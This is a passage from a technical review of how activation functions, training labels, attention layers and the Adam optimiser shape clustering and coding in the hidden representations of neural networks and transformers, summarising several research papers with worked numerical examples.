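The inputs came from four Gaussian clusters with randomly placed centres x₁ to x₄. The first two clusters had one label and the last two had the other. For each condition, Alleman and colleagues trained 20 networks with one hidden layer. They trained only the first layer and fixed every output weight at 1 or −1, but the results were much the same when they trained the output weights too. Because the inputs already form four clusters, the experiment tests whether a network keeps the four or merges them into two.

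Tanh and ReLU networks both learned to separate the classes well, but tanh networks moved towards the geometry of the labels, while ReLU networks kept more of the geometry of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues saw this difference when they trained linear classifiers on the hidden layer to recover groupings that the network had not learned, such as x₁ and x₃ against x₂ and x₄. The classifiers were accurate for both kinds of network, but as the network trained, their accuracy rose with ReLU and fell with tanh.

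In another test, a classifier trained to distinguish a cluster of one class from a cluster of the other was tested on the remaining two clusters. It worked better with tanh, because the direction from one class to the other was nearly the same for both pairs of clusters.

### Why ReLU neurons specialise

The difference comes from how each function changes the updates to a neuron's weights. For a hidden neuron with incoming weights w and activation function f, the update is proportional to

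Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where εᵢ is the output error on input i multiplied by the neuron's output weight. Alleman and colleagues assume that the errors on all four clusters are equally large. For a neuron that supports the first class, ε is then positive for x₁ and x₂ and negative for x₃ and x₄.

Without an activation function, f′ is always 1, so every update points along the class axis, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. All the neurons turn towards this direction or directly away from it, whatever their starting weights.

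With a nonlinear activation function, the slope f′ determines how much each cluster contributes. Suppose the four cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the neuron's weighted input w·x starts at 0.5 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. Suppose also that the errors on each cluster add up to 2 over a training run with small steps.

ReLU has a slope of 1 at 0.5 and 0 at −0.3, so the weighted input for x₁ rises to 2.5, while the one for x₂ stays at −0.3. The neuron now responds strongly to x₁ and not at all to x₂, although both have the same label. Tanh has slopes of 0.79 and 0.92 at the same two points, so the weighted input for x₂ rises more than the one for x₁. The weighted inputs end at about 1.35 for x₁ and 1.11 for x₂, which reduces the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.24 and makes the neuron a detector for the class.

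A ReLU neuron can also come to represent the whole class if it starts out active for both x₁ and x₂, because both responses then grow by the same amount. With perpendicular centres and random starting weights, about half the neurons start out active for exactly one of the two clusters, so a ReLU layer ends up with a mixture of class detectors and cluster detectors. Yang and colleagues' proof for merged labels relies on a similar effect, in which neurons learn faster from inputs that already activate them.

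Saturation therefore merges inputs in two ways. The flat ends of tanh map different inputs to nearly the same output, which is the effect discussed in the dispute over compression. They also stop the weights from strengthening a distinction that is not needed to predict the labels.

### Class separation and noise

Alleman and colleagues then varied the positions of the four centres, from all equally far apart to a square with each class on two opposite corners (XOR). In the XOR arrangement, x₁ + x₂ equals x₃ + x₄, so the class axis has zero length and the alignment between inputs and labels is zero.

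In the XOR task, a single layer cannot produce the geometry of the labels, and the hidden layer did not take on that geometry with either tanh or ReLU. But tanh networks discarded most of the input geometry once the separation between the classes passed a small threshold. ReLU networks changed more gradually and preserved clear signs of the input geometry at every setting.

Noise in the training inputs had the opposite effect on tanh networks. As the noise increased, their representations switched abruptly from the geometry of the labels to that of the inputs. The switch came at a higher noise level when the classes were further apart, probably because noise makes it harder for the weights to align with the class axis. Alleman and colleagues always measured the representations with the same amount of noise, so the switch reflects what the networks had learned.

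ReLU networks changed less. Moderate noise made them somewhat more label-like, because neurons that initially favoured one cluster could still turn towards the class axis. Very strong noise reversed this effect, and Alleman and colleagues leave the reason open.

So tanh does not always merge inputs with the same label. Even when the labels stay the same, a tanh network can merge the four clusters or keep them apart, depending on their spacing and the noise.

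### More clusters, more layers and photographs

The pattern also held in larger artificial tasks. Alleman and colleagues generated tasks with 8 or 32 input clusters, between 1 and 31 binary targets, and a preset alignment between inputs and labels. As this alignment rose, the target alignment of the hidden layer always rose more steeply with tanh than with ReLU. In some tasks with few targets, however, classifiers transferred between clusters about equally well with both functions.

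In networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, target alignment increased and input alignment decreased from layer to layer. The last hidden layer was again more label-like in tanh networks, and the difference was larger on the harder of two tasks.

Alleman and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs. They grouped the ten classes into five pairs and gave each pair one label. The experiment resembles Yang and colleagues' but also compares activation functions. The representations in tanh networks again matched the labels more closely than those in ReLU networks, though the size of the effect varied. ReLU, as well as the photographs, may therefore have contributed to the traces of the original classes in Yang and colleagues' networks.

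### Which property of tanh matters

Unlike ReLU, tanh flattens out at both ends and is nearly a straight line around zero. Alleman and colleagues tested these properties separately. They capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat below 0 and above 1 but keeps the kink at zero, and networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that zero lay on its straight part made the representations only slightly more label-like, so flattening at both ends is the more important property.

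Capped ReLU lacks tanh's symmetry under sign flips, yet the two functions produced nearly the same geometry, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on symmetry groups. But capped ReLU is symmetric about its own midpoint, so a stricter test would use a function that flattens at both ends and follows a different curve at each end.

The scale of the starting weights can also affect whether a network's representations reflect the structure of its inputs or of its task. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, networks had to judge different features of the same inputs in different contexts. Networks with large starting weights mostly kept the geometry of the inputs, while those with small starting weights learned to suppress the irrelevant feature in each context. To compare activation functions fairly, researchers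 may need to match networks on how much training changes their weights, as well as on accuracy.

### Which neurons represent the classes

Kernels do not show which neurons carry the information. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) illustrates this by comparing two networks with two classes. Each class activates only one neuron in the first network and half the neurons in the second. The two kernels are the same up to scale, so their alignment is 1.

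Instead of following a training run, van Meegen and Sompolinsky calculated how probable each setting of the weights is, given the training data. The probability of the weights Θ is proportional to

exp(−loss(Θ)/T) × prior(Θ).

The prior on each weight is a Gaussian, which makes small weights more probable. T sets how strictly the network must fit the data. As T approaches zero, only weights that fit the training data exactly remain possible, and the prior determines which of them are typical. In practice, sampling from this distribution amounts to training for a long time with added noise and weight decay.

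The network's output is (1/N) Σ aᵢφ(zᵢ), where N is the number of hidden neurons, zᵢ is the input to neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. Random contributions from N neurons add up to only about √N, so they almost vanish after division by N. The neurons must therefore learn contributions that reinforce each other. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also tightened the prior on the output weights as the training set grew, because the weights would otherwise grow and undo the effect of the division.

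The first experiment used inputs that were all perpendicular to each other and randomly assigned to three classes. The inputs had no groups of their own, so any grouping in the hidden layer had to come from the labels. The classes were visible in the kernels with all three activation functions, but the way neurons represented them differed between the functions.

| Activation function | Coding scheme | How the last hidden layer represents the classes |
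|---|---|---|
| None | Graded | Every neuron responds to all classes, with different strengths |
| Sigmoid, from 0 to 1 | Redundant | Large groups of neurons each respond to the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | Sparse | A few very active neurons each respond to one class, and the rest barely distinguish the classes |

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the first scheme "analog". With ReLU, only three of the 500 neurons represented the three classes.

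A calculation suggests why sigmoid networks use many neurons to produce an output. Suppose the output is the average of 500 neurons' weighted activities and has to equal 1. If each neuron has an activity of 1 and an output weight of 1, the squared output weights add up to 500. A sigmoid neuron's activity cannot exceed 1, so a single neuron would need an output weight of 500, whose square is 250,000. The prior makes such a weight extremely unlikely.

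A single ReLU neuron can produce the same output with an activity and an output weight of about 22.4 each. The square of its output weight is again 500, so using only one neuron doesn't increase the total squared output weight. This explains only why sparse coding is possible with ReLU, and showing that it is typical requires the full theory.

### The labels change the code

The set of codes in a sigmoid network also depends on the target values that represent the labels. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky kept the target for the correct class at 1 and raised the target for the other classes from 0.1 to 0.5. They wrote each code with one digit per class, so 1-1-0 means that the first two of three classes activate the neuron and the third does not.

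With a target of 0.1 for the wrong classes, the layer contained all three single-class codes and all three codes for pairs of classes. At 0.3, only one single-class code remained, and at 0.4 there were none. At 0.5, a few neurons responded to all three classes. The inputs, the classes and the activation function stayed the same, and the classes' label vectors remained equally far apart. The codes of individual neurons therefore depend on details of the labels that do not affect how the classes relate to each other.

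### Similar kernels or different ones

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found similar kernels for all their activation functions, whereas Alleman and colleagues found clearly different ones for tanh and ReLU. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, van Meegen and Sompolinsky used perpendicular inputs with random labels, which have no clusters that a ReLU network could preserve. Second, in Alleman and colleagues' account, ReLU neurons specialise because they amplify selectivity already present in their random starting weights, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky's long sampling with noise could erase the influence of those weights. Training networks with both activation functions on the four-cluster task under both procedures would show which difference matters.

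### Why nonlinear codes freeze

Swapping two neurons together with their weights gives a network that is as probable as the original, but sampling cannot always move from one to the other. In the sigmoid and ReLU networks, neurons in the last hidden layer kept their codes for as long as the sampling ran. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the same rules apply to all neurons but the neurons have fixed, different roles in each solution.

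In a linear network, every rotated version of the hidden layer is also equally probable. Because rotations are continuous, the network can drift from one arrangement to another through intermediate arrangements that are equally good. In the experiments, the output weights of the linear networks kept changing and followed a Gaussian distribution, so no neuron had a fixed role. With a sigmoid or ReLU, most rotations change what the network computes. Solutions that differ only by swapped neurons are therefore separate, and the network would have to pass through very improbable weights to get from one to another.

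Freezing also depends on the layer. In sigmoid networks with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer changed their codes during sampling, although the layer as a whole kept the same set of codes. In ReLU networks, both layers froze.

### Clusters that do not shrink to points

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky relate the redundant and sparse schemes to neural collapse. In both, the average responses to the classes form the same evenly spaced arrangement. Neural collapse allows any rotation of this arrangement, whereas the coding schemes allow only reorderings of the neurons.

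Unlike in neural collapse, the variation within each class does not disappear. The formulas for linear networks give an example with one hidden layer, perpendicular inputs of a standard length, and two equally common classes with targets of 1 and −1. The average kernel entry is 2 for an input with itself, 1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes. The variance within classes therefore equals the variance between them, a ratio of 1, compared with 1/3 for a uniform line cut in half. The classes are still obvious in the kernel because the variation within each class spreads over hundreds of directions.

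This variation remains because the theory describes typical weights, not the smallest ones. Minimising the squared weights removes variation that does not affect the output, but sampling keeps the random part that the prior allows.

These schemes may also be rare in ordinary training. They seem to require a prior that tightens as the training set grows, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky know of no common training method that adjusts weight decay in this way. The two researchers also obtained the schemes without added noise, so noise is not essential.

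### From random labels to photographs

The same three schemes appeared when networks with 100 neurons learned the first three MNIST digits from 100 examples, and they largely carried over to new images. A sigmoid network trained on three classes of CIFAR-10, again with 100 examples, used redundant coding for the training images but not for new ones, and it generalised poorly. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on all 50,000 images and ten classes, reached 45 per cent accuracy, and its codes carried over to new images to varying degrees.

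The activation function produced a recognisable scheme on the training data even when the labels were random or the network generalised badly. The data determined whether new images followed the scheme. Clear codes did not guarantee much better predictions. In linear networks, learning the hidden features left the average prediction exactly the same as with random features and only reduced the variation around it.

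### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, so it can remember earlier inputs. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 neurons with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions. For each function, they trained 100 networks with Dale's law, which makes each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory, and 100 without it. They compared the best 50 networks of each type, which performed about equally well.

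In the main task, the network receives a motion signal and a colour signal, each pointing left or right with varying strength. A context cue determines which signal it should use for its choice. Tolmachev and Engel held the inputs constant and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that no longer change. The activity settles at stable fixed points.

In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the stable points formed elongated clusters for left and right within each context. In tanh networks, the stable points spread almost evenly over two sheets, one for each context, and the networks preserved more of the irrelevant signal. Alleman and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with tanh networks discarding more of the information that the labels did not need.

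The context task is not linearly separable, because the same motion and colour signals can require opposite choices. That alone cannot explain the reversal, since Alleman and colleagues' deep tanh networks were more label-like even on tasks that were not linearly separable. The recurrent networks also differed in having feedback, a penalty on squared activity, and non-negative input and output weights. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

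Surprisingly, sigmoid networks also resembled ReLU networks on the context task, even though the sigmoid flattens at both ends, the property that made capped ReLU behave like tanh. With free weights and biases, sigmoid and tanh networks can compute the same functions, but the training conditions remove this equivalence. A penalty on activity pulls a sigmoid neuron towards the lower flat end of its curve, where it is silent, and a tanh neuron towards the steepest part. Which activation functions behave alike may therefore depend on what the training penalises.

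The effect of the activation function also depends on the task. Tolmachev and Engel trained the same types of network to report whether a number exceeded 0.5, and to remember a number and repeat it later. On these tasks, sigmoid networks were often as different from ReLU networks as from tanh networks.

Dale's law, which restricts the signs of a network's weights, also affected clustering, though less than the activation function did. On the context task, the activity of ReLU and sigmoid networks grouped by context and choice when they obeyed the law, and varied more continuously when they did not. Tanh networks looked the same either way.

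Untrained networks with different activation functions already had different patterns of activity, and training amplified the differences. The fixed points are better evidence of learning, because they were largely indistinguishable between activation functions before training.

### Two ways to ignore a signal

To find out how the networks ignored the irrelevant signal, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node model to each of the ten best networks of every type. On average, the models reproduced between 71 and 92 per cent of the variance in the networks' activity, depending on the type.

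In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context cue inhibited the nodes that received the irrelevant signal. In tanh networks, the cue pushed the irrelevant signal's nodes to the upper flat end of the tanh curve and the relevant signal's nodes to the lower flat end. The outputs of the two groups cancelled before the signals arrived. The relevant signal then moved its nodes onto the steep part of the curve, while the irrelevant signal only pushed its nodes further along the flat part.

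The two mechanisms respond differently to signals stronger than any in training. Suppose the cue contributes −2 to an irrelevant ReLU node. A signal of 1 leaves the node inactive, but a signal of 5 raises its activity to 3. If the cue contributes 3 to an irrelevant tanh node, the activity is 0.995, and a signal of 5 raises it only to 1.000. In the simulations, strong irrelevant signals biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks, so the difference in representations reflected a difference in computation.

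Some tasks suit one activation function better because they need discrete states. Tolmachev and Engel give the example of storing three independent bits, which a tanh network can do with three neurons. If a tanh neuron feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2, its activity settles at about 0.96 or −0.96. A single ReLU neuron cannot hold two such states, so a ReLU network needs a larger circuit to store the bits. The single neuron's activity dies away if the feedback weight is below 1, can grow without limit if it is above 1, and can stay at any positive value if it is exactly 1.

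*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), however, reports that the bias towards simplicity can be so strong on many neuroscience-style tasks that different networks reach effectively the same minimal solution. The two findings are compatible if solutions are similar among networks with the same activation function but differ between activation functions. The findings may also describe different levels of detail, since Tolmachev and Engel note that for some tasks, fixed points are connected in the same pattern across architectures even though they lie in different places.

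### Separating the effects

The task most clearly affects which inputs are grouped together. When the labels were random and the inputs perpendicular, only the labels could have grouped the inputs, and the same classes appeared in the kernels of linear, sigmoid and ReLU networks.

The activation function most clearly affected how networks distributed coding across neurons. Sigmoid networks used redundant coding for random labels, digits and photographs, while ReLU networks used sparse coding for random labels and digits. These schemes depend on the neuron axes, so kernel-based measures cannot detect them.

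How far a network merges inputs with the same label depends on the combination of task and activation function. Tanh merged clusters when the classes were well separated and the noise was low, but not in the XOR task or with strong noise. In the recurrent networks, tanh preserved more irrelevant information than ReLU did. No single ranking of activation functions by how strongly they cluster would hold for all these tasks.

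None of these studies tested an isotropic activation function, and doing so would help to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of the choice of axes. Under van Meegen and Sompolinsky's Gaussian prior, rotating the hidden layer of a network with such a function would leave the network equally probable, as it does for a linear network. The neurons should then represent the classes in graded amounts, even though the network is nonlinear. Finding redundant or sparse coding would count against this prediction.

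## Clustering in transformers and language models

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, both the activation function and the attention layers could create clusters. Attention layers repeatedly average the vectors in a text, which tends to draw them together. Language models also have an unusual task, predicting the next word, and are typically trained with Adam, an unusual optimiser that treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

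A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector. Each block contains an attention layer, in which the tokens interact, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately by applying two affine maps with an activation function between them. Both layers add their output to the token's existing vector.

### One averaging step

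The attention output for token i is a weighted sum over all tokens in the text:

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxₖ).

Q, K and V are learned matrices. The weights Pᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so if V is the identity matrix, each token's output is a weighted average of the tokens. If Q and K are also identity matrices, the average gives more weight to tokens that point in a similar direction to the original token, and a larger β strengthens this effect.

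Suppose all three matrices are the identity, β is 1, and a text has three tokens of length 1 at angles of 0, 30 and 90 degrees. For the first token, the weights are 0.45 on itself, 0.39 on the second token and 0.16 on the third, which gives a weighted average of (0.78, 0.36). Adding this to the token's vector (1, 0) gives (1.78, 0.36), which points at 11 degrees. Normalisation then returns it to length 1. The table shows the results for all three tokens and for a larger β.

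| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| After one step, β = 1 | 11° | 31° | 75° |
| After one step, β = 10 | 3° | 27° | 90° |

With β = 1, all three tokens move closer together. With β = 10, the first two approach each other while the third hardly moves, so the tokens start to form two groups.

This calculation uses no labels, training or special axes. Rotating all three tokens first would rotate the results by the same angle, because the weights depend only on dot products. So an architecture that treats all directions alike can still create clusters, and making the activation functions isotropic would not remove this source of clustering.

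These clusters consist of tokens from the same text, whereas those in earlier sections consisted of separate inputs, such as photographs, which do not interact when a trained network processes them.

### What happens after many steps

In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) studied attention with the same weights in every layer. They treated depth as continuous time and left out feed-forward layers, normalisation and multiple heads (several attention operations in parallel). Without normalisation the vectors usually grow exponentially, so the main results describe vectors rescaled to cancel this growth.

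The shape of the clusters depends on V. If V is the identity and QᵀK is positive definite, each rescaled token converges either to the origin or to the boundary of a convex polytope. In simulations, the tokens usually ended up at the polytope's corners, and there were far fewer corners than tokens. If V amplifies one direction more than all others, and Q and K meet a condition along that direction, the tokens converge to at most three parallel hyperplanes, so they cluster in one coordinate but can vary in the others. If V is minus the identity and QᵀK is the identity, all the tokens shrink to the origin.

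In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues added normalisation by keeping every token at length 1, which places the tokens on a sphere. They set Q, K and V to the identity for most of the analysis. In three or more dimensions, a theorem from research on synchronisation then implies that all the tokens converge to a single point, for any β and almost any starting positions. If the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast for any fixed Q and K, as long as V is the identity. Random tokens almost surely start in the same half if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

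When V is minus the identity, normalised tokens repel each other instead of merging. V is learned, so the form of attention does not by itself determine whether tokens cluster. However, simulations with random Q, K and V also produced clusters, so clustering does not require identity matrices.

### Why tokens can stay apart

If all the tokens in a model merged, different words would have the same representation. Real transformers have a limited number of layers, and their tokens can approach a single point extremely slowly.

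For tokens that all start at the same angle to each other, Geshkovski and colleagues derived an equation for the cosine ρ between any two of them:

dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)(1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ)),

where n is the number of tokens and one unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. If 32 tokens start perpendicular to each other, the cosine reaches 0.5 after about 2 units with β = 1, but only after about 175 units with β = 9. After 24 units with β = 9, it is still below 0.01. The same theorem about the final state applies in both cases, but for a 24-layer network it is relevant only in the first.

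Before they merge completely, tokens can spend a long time in several clusters. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw tokens settle temporarily into two clusters with β = 4 and three with β = 9, but left a proof as an open problem. Mathematicians have since proved much of this behaviour. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews a result for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group contracts in a time proportional to β, and the groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. When β is very large, the closest pair of clusters merges first.

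Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, showed that tokens need not start in groups to form clusters. They proved that very many tokens, initially spread randomly and evenly over the sphere, stay near a structured intermediate state whose pattern depends on β. According to Rigollet, this approach suggests that the number of clusters is proportional to √β, so quadrupling β would roughly double it.

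Where a model normalises its vectors also affects how fast tokens merge. The model above normalises them after each attention step. Many language models instead normalise a copy of each vector before attention and let the original grow. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only about 6. Rigollet shows that for tokens at equal angles, 1 − ρ then shrinks as 1/t² instead of e^(−2t), so the tokens still merge eventually, but much more slowly.

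Long texts have the opposite effect, because the average includes more tokens. If every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5, the critical value of β for a single attention layer is about 2 log n, where n is the number of tokens. This is about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 23 for 100,000. Well below this value, the attention outputs for all tokens point in nearly the same direction, while well above it, each token's output depends almost entirely on the token itself. These are approximations from the limit as n goes to infinity. Rigollet notes that several long-context models, including Qwen, increase β in proportion to log n.

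*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies a different limit, in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of tokens. In its simplified model, tokens give no weight to themselves. Above a certain β, the model has a large family of fixed points with multiple clusters, from a few big ones to very many small ones. Several clusters can therefore be an end state of attention as well as an intermediate stage.

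### From the model to trained transformers

Geshkovski and colleagues compared their theory with ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model that uses the same weights in every layer. They fed it a paragraph from Wikipedia and calculated the cosines between its tokens. The cosines moved towards 1 over the 24 layers, and got even closer when the team ran the model for 48 layers.

This one example does not show whether attention or training caused the clustering. But Rigollet reports that the average cosine also rose with depth in a transformer with random weights, so training is not necessary for tokens to move together.

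Feed-forward layers could affect clustering, since they move each token separately. The theorems in the two 2023 papers omit them. Álvarez-López (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, added them to a model with very many tokens and found that they need not counteract clustering. Even where attention alone allows the tokens to remain spread out continuously, the stationary states with a feed-forward layer are generically discrete or otherwise concentrated on small parts of the sphere. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) treats the feed-forward layer as an external force and examines how strong it must be to bring all the tokens to one point.

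Training can also reverse the clustering. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), attention is fixed and noisy, and only the feed-forward layer learns. The trained model can cluster its tokens in early layers, keep them together through most of its depth, and separate them near the end. The paper does not verify the mechanism in pretrained transformers, but if real language models behave this way, measurements at a middle layer and at the last layer could support opposite conclusions about the same network.

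### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model converts the last-layer vector h of the context (the text so far) into one score per token in its vocabulary, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities for the next token. Next-token prediction is therefore classification with one class per token. The natural counterpart of neural collapse would be for all contexts followed by "dog" to share one last-layer vector, and all contexts followed by "house" to share another.

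Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four ways in which this task differs from the image tasks that produce neural collapse:

1. The vocabulary is much larger than the width of the network. A layer of d neurons can hold at most d + 1 evenly spaced class means, but vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.
2. Some tokens are far more common than others.
3. The same context can have different continuations.
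4. Training usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the network fits it perfectly.

Ambiguous contexts are the most serious obstacle to complete collapse. Over half of the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used began with "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in about three-quarters of these. The network gives this opening the same vector every time, so the vector belongs to the comma's class in some stories and to other classes in the rest. These classes therefore cannot each shrink to a separate point.

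Ambiguity about the next word limits how far apart training should push the scores of the possible words. Suppose a comma follows a certain context three quarters of the time, and the same other word follows it the rest of the time. The loss on this context is lowest when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.75, which requires the comma's score to exceed the other word's by log 3, or about 1.1. An image classifier with unambiguous labels can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others.

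The best representation may therefore reflect the probabilities of the possible next tokens rather than the token that came next. These probabilities can vary almost continuously between contexts. In the regression experiments of Andriopoulos and colleagues, continuous targets led to representations that lay in a continuous subspace rather than at a few points. If the same reasoning applies to language, next-token prediction favours clusters only where many contexts have similar continuations.

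### Collapse in 230 small language models

Wu and Papyan trained transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with about 1,500 words a child might use. The stories contain 29,233 distinct tokens because of how the model splits text. Each token appeared as the next token about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

The models came in 30 sizes, with widths from 64 to 1,024, between 1 and 12 layers, and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. Training lasted 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. For each model, Wu and Papyan calculated the average last-layer vector μ_c for every token c, over all the contexts that c followed. They then measured the spread within classes for every pair of tokens as

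(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴),

where σ_c² is the average squared distance of those vectors from μ_c.

This number fell sharply in larger models, with width mattering more than depth, and it also fell with more training and stronger weight decay. Because of the fourth power, however, it depends on the length of the vectors as well as on clustering. Doubling the length of every vector would quarter it, whereas the usual ratio, with a second power, would stay the same. Wu and Papyan also found that the class means moved further from their overall mean as width and training increased. Part of the fall could therefore reflect longer vectors rather than tighter clusters, and repeating the measurement with the usual ratio would show how much.

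The class means could not form a simplex, because even the widest models had room for only 1,025 equidistant means. They did spread more evenly over a sphere as the models grew. The average cosine between pairs of class means levelled off at about 0.001, but the individual cosines varied more in larger models, so the means for some tokens remained much closer together than others.

Models with more collapse usually predicted unseen stories better. Larger models tend to predict better anyway, so Wu and Papyan also compared 21 models with two layers and a width of 768 that differed only in the order of their training data. The table shows how each property changed with size and training, and how strongly it correlated with the loss on unseen stories among the 21 models. An R² of 1 would mean the property predicted the loss perfectly, and p estimates how often chance alone would produce a correlation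 at least that strong.

| Property | Larger or longer-trained models | R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | Falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Angles vary more with size | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread over the sphere | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Class means match the final layer's weights | No consistent change | 0.32 | 0.006 |
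| The match is similar for all classes | Improves | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| Nearest-mean rule agrees with the model | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Spread within classes is the property closest to clustering, and its result barely passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A common correction for seven tests lowers that threshold to about 0.007, which only three of the properties meet. Those three describe how the classes are arranged and how the model uses them, so better predictions are linked less strongly to tighter clusters than to neural collapse as a whole. The 21 models were also small and trained for a single pass over the data.

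Attention can't pull together contexts from different stories, because the model processes each story separately or at most in chunks. Vectors with the same next token must therefore be close mainly because the weights map similar contexts to similar places. This makes training on the task a likely cause, but Wu and Papyan did not vary the task or the activation function. Giving pairs of tokens a shared label, as Yang and colleagues did with photographs, could test the task's role. If the labels cause the clustering, the vectors for the two tokens' contexts should move closer together.

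### How Adam singles out the axes

The proof for isotropic layers required that rotating the coordinate system also rotate the optimiser's steps. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. It therefore changes weights with consistently small gradients by about as much as weights with large ones.

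For example, suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0). The loss and the gradient are the same in both cases, but Adam's step depends on the choice of axes.

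The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. The feed-forward layers apply their activation functions after a linear map, not directly to the stream's coordinates. Rotating the stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would therefore leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, so no coordinate should be special.

Tim Dettmers nevertheless found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. To find out why, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 128 texts.

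They also measured kurtosis, which shows how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If a vector points in a random direction, its coordinates look like samples from a Gaussian, and their kurtosis is close to 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 1 and the rest are 0, the kurtosis is about 1,278. The kurtosis of the trained model's vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

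### Ruling out other causes

LayerNorm, the normalisation step, was the first suspected cause of the transformer's extreme activation values, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each one separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. The model performed equally well, but its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

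Rounding error was another possible explanation, since computers store numbers with limited precision along particular axes. Rotating the trained model changed its loss very little. Elhage and colleagues then trained two new models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each connection. Both performed about as well as the original.

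In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself fell to almost exactly 3. The extreme values reappeared with the shared rotation, in the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed, but only small traces remained with separate rotations. The alignment therefore followed the axes in which the layers stored their weights, and became strong only when all the layers shared the same ones.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the effect to Adam because it treats exactly these axes as special. They did not train a model with a different optimiser, and they left open the possibility of another mechanism. Caples and Neuhaus attribute the effect to Adam in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Caples explains that stochastic gradient descent neither favours nor opposes alignment with the axes, so training from a random start is very unlikely to produce it. He expects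 a model trained first with Adam and then with stochastic gradient descent to keep its special axes.

A fair comparison of Adam with stochastic gradient descent would need models that reach a similar loss. Adding a third optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices in a way that respects rotations could show whether the cause is adaptive scaling in general or Adam's separate scaling of each weight.

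Adam cannot have caused the beams in Bird's autoencoders, which were trained using gradient descent with momentum, so axis alignment can have more than one cause. A network with isotropic activation functions could still develop axis alignment if it is trained with Adam.

### Large coordinates can look like clusters

Kurtosis detects axis alignment, not clustering. If all the token representations in a text merged at a single point in a random direction, their kurtosis would still be about 3.

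But large coordinates can affect some measures of clustering. Suppose each token has 1,280 coordinates that vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the cosine between two tokens is close to 0. If ten coordinates are instead 20 in every token, the cosine rises to about 0.76, although the other coordinates are as spread out as before. Subtracting the average token removes this effect. Rising cosines in a trained transformer, such as those in ALBERT, could therefore partly reflect a large component that all the tokens share. Wu and Papyan's measure avoids this problem because it uses only distances between vectors.

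### An experiment with isotropic activations

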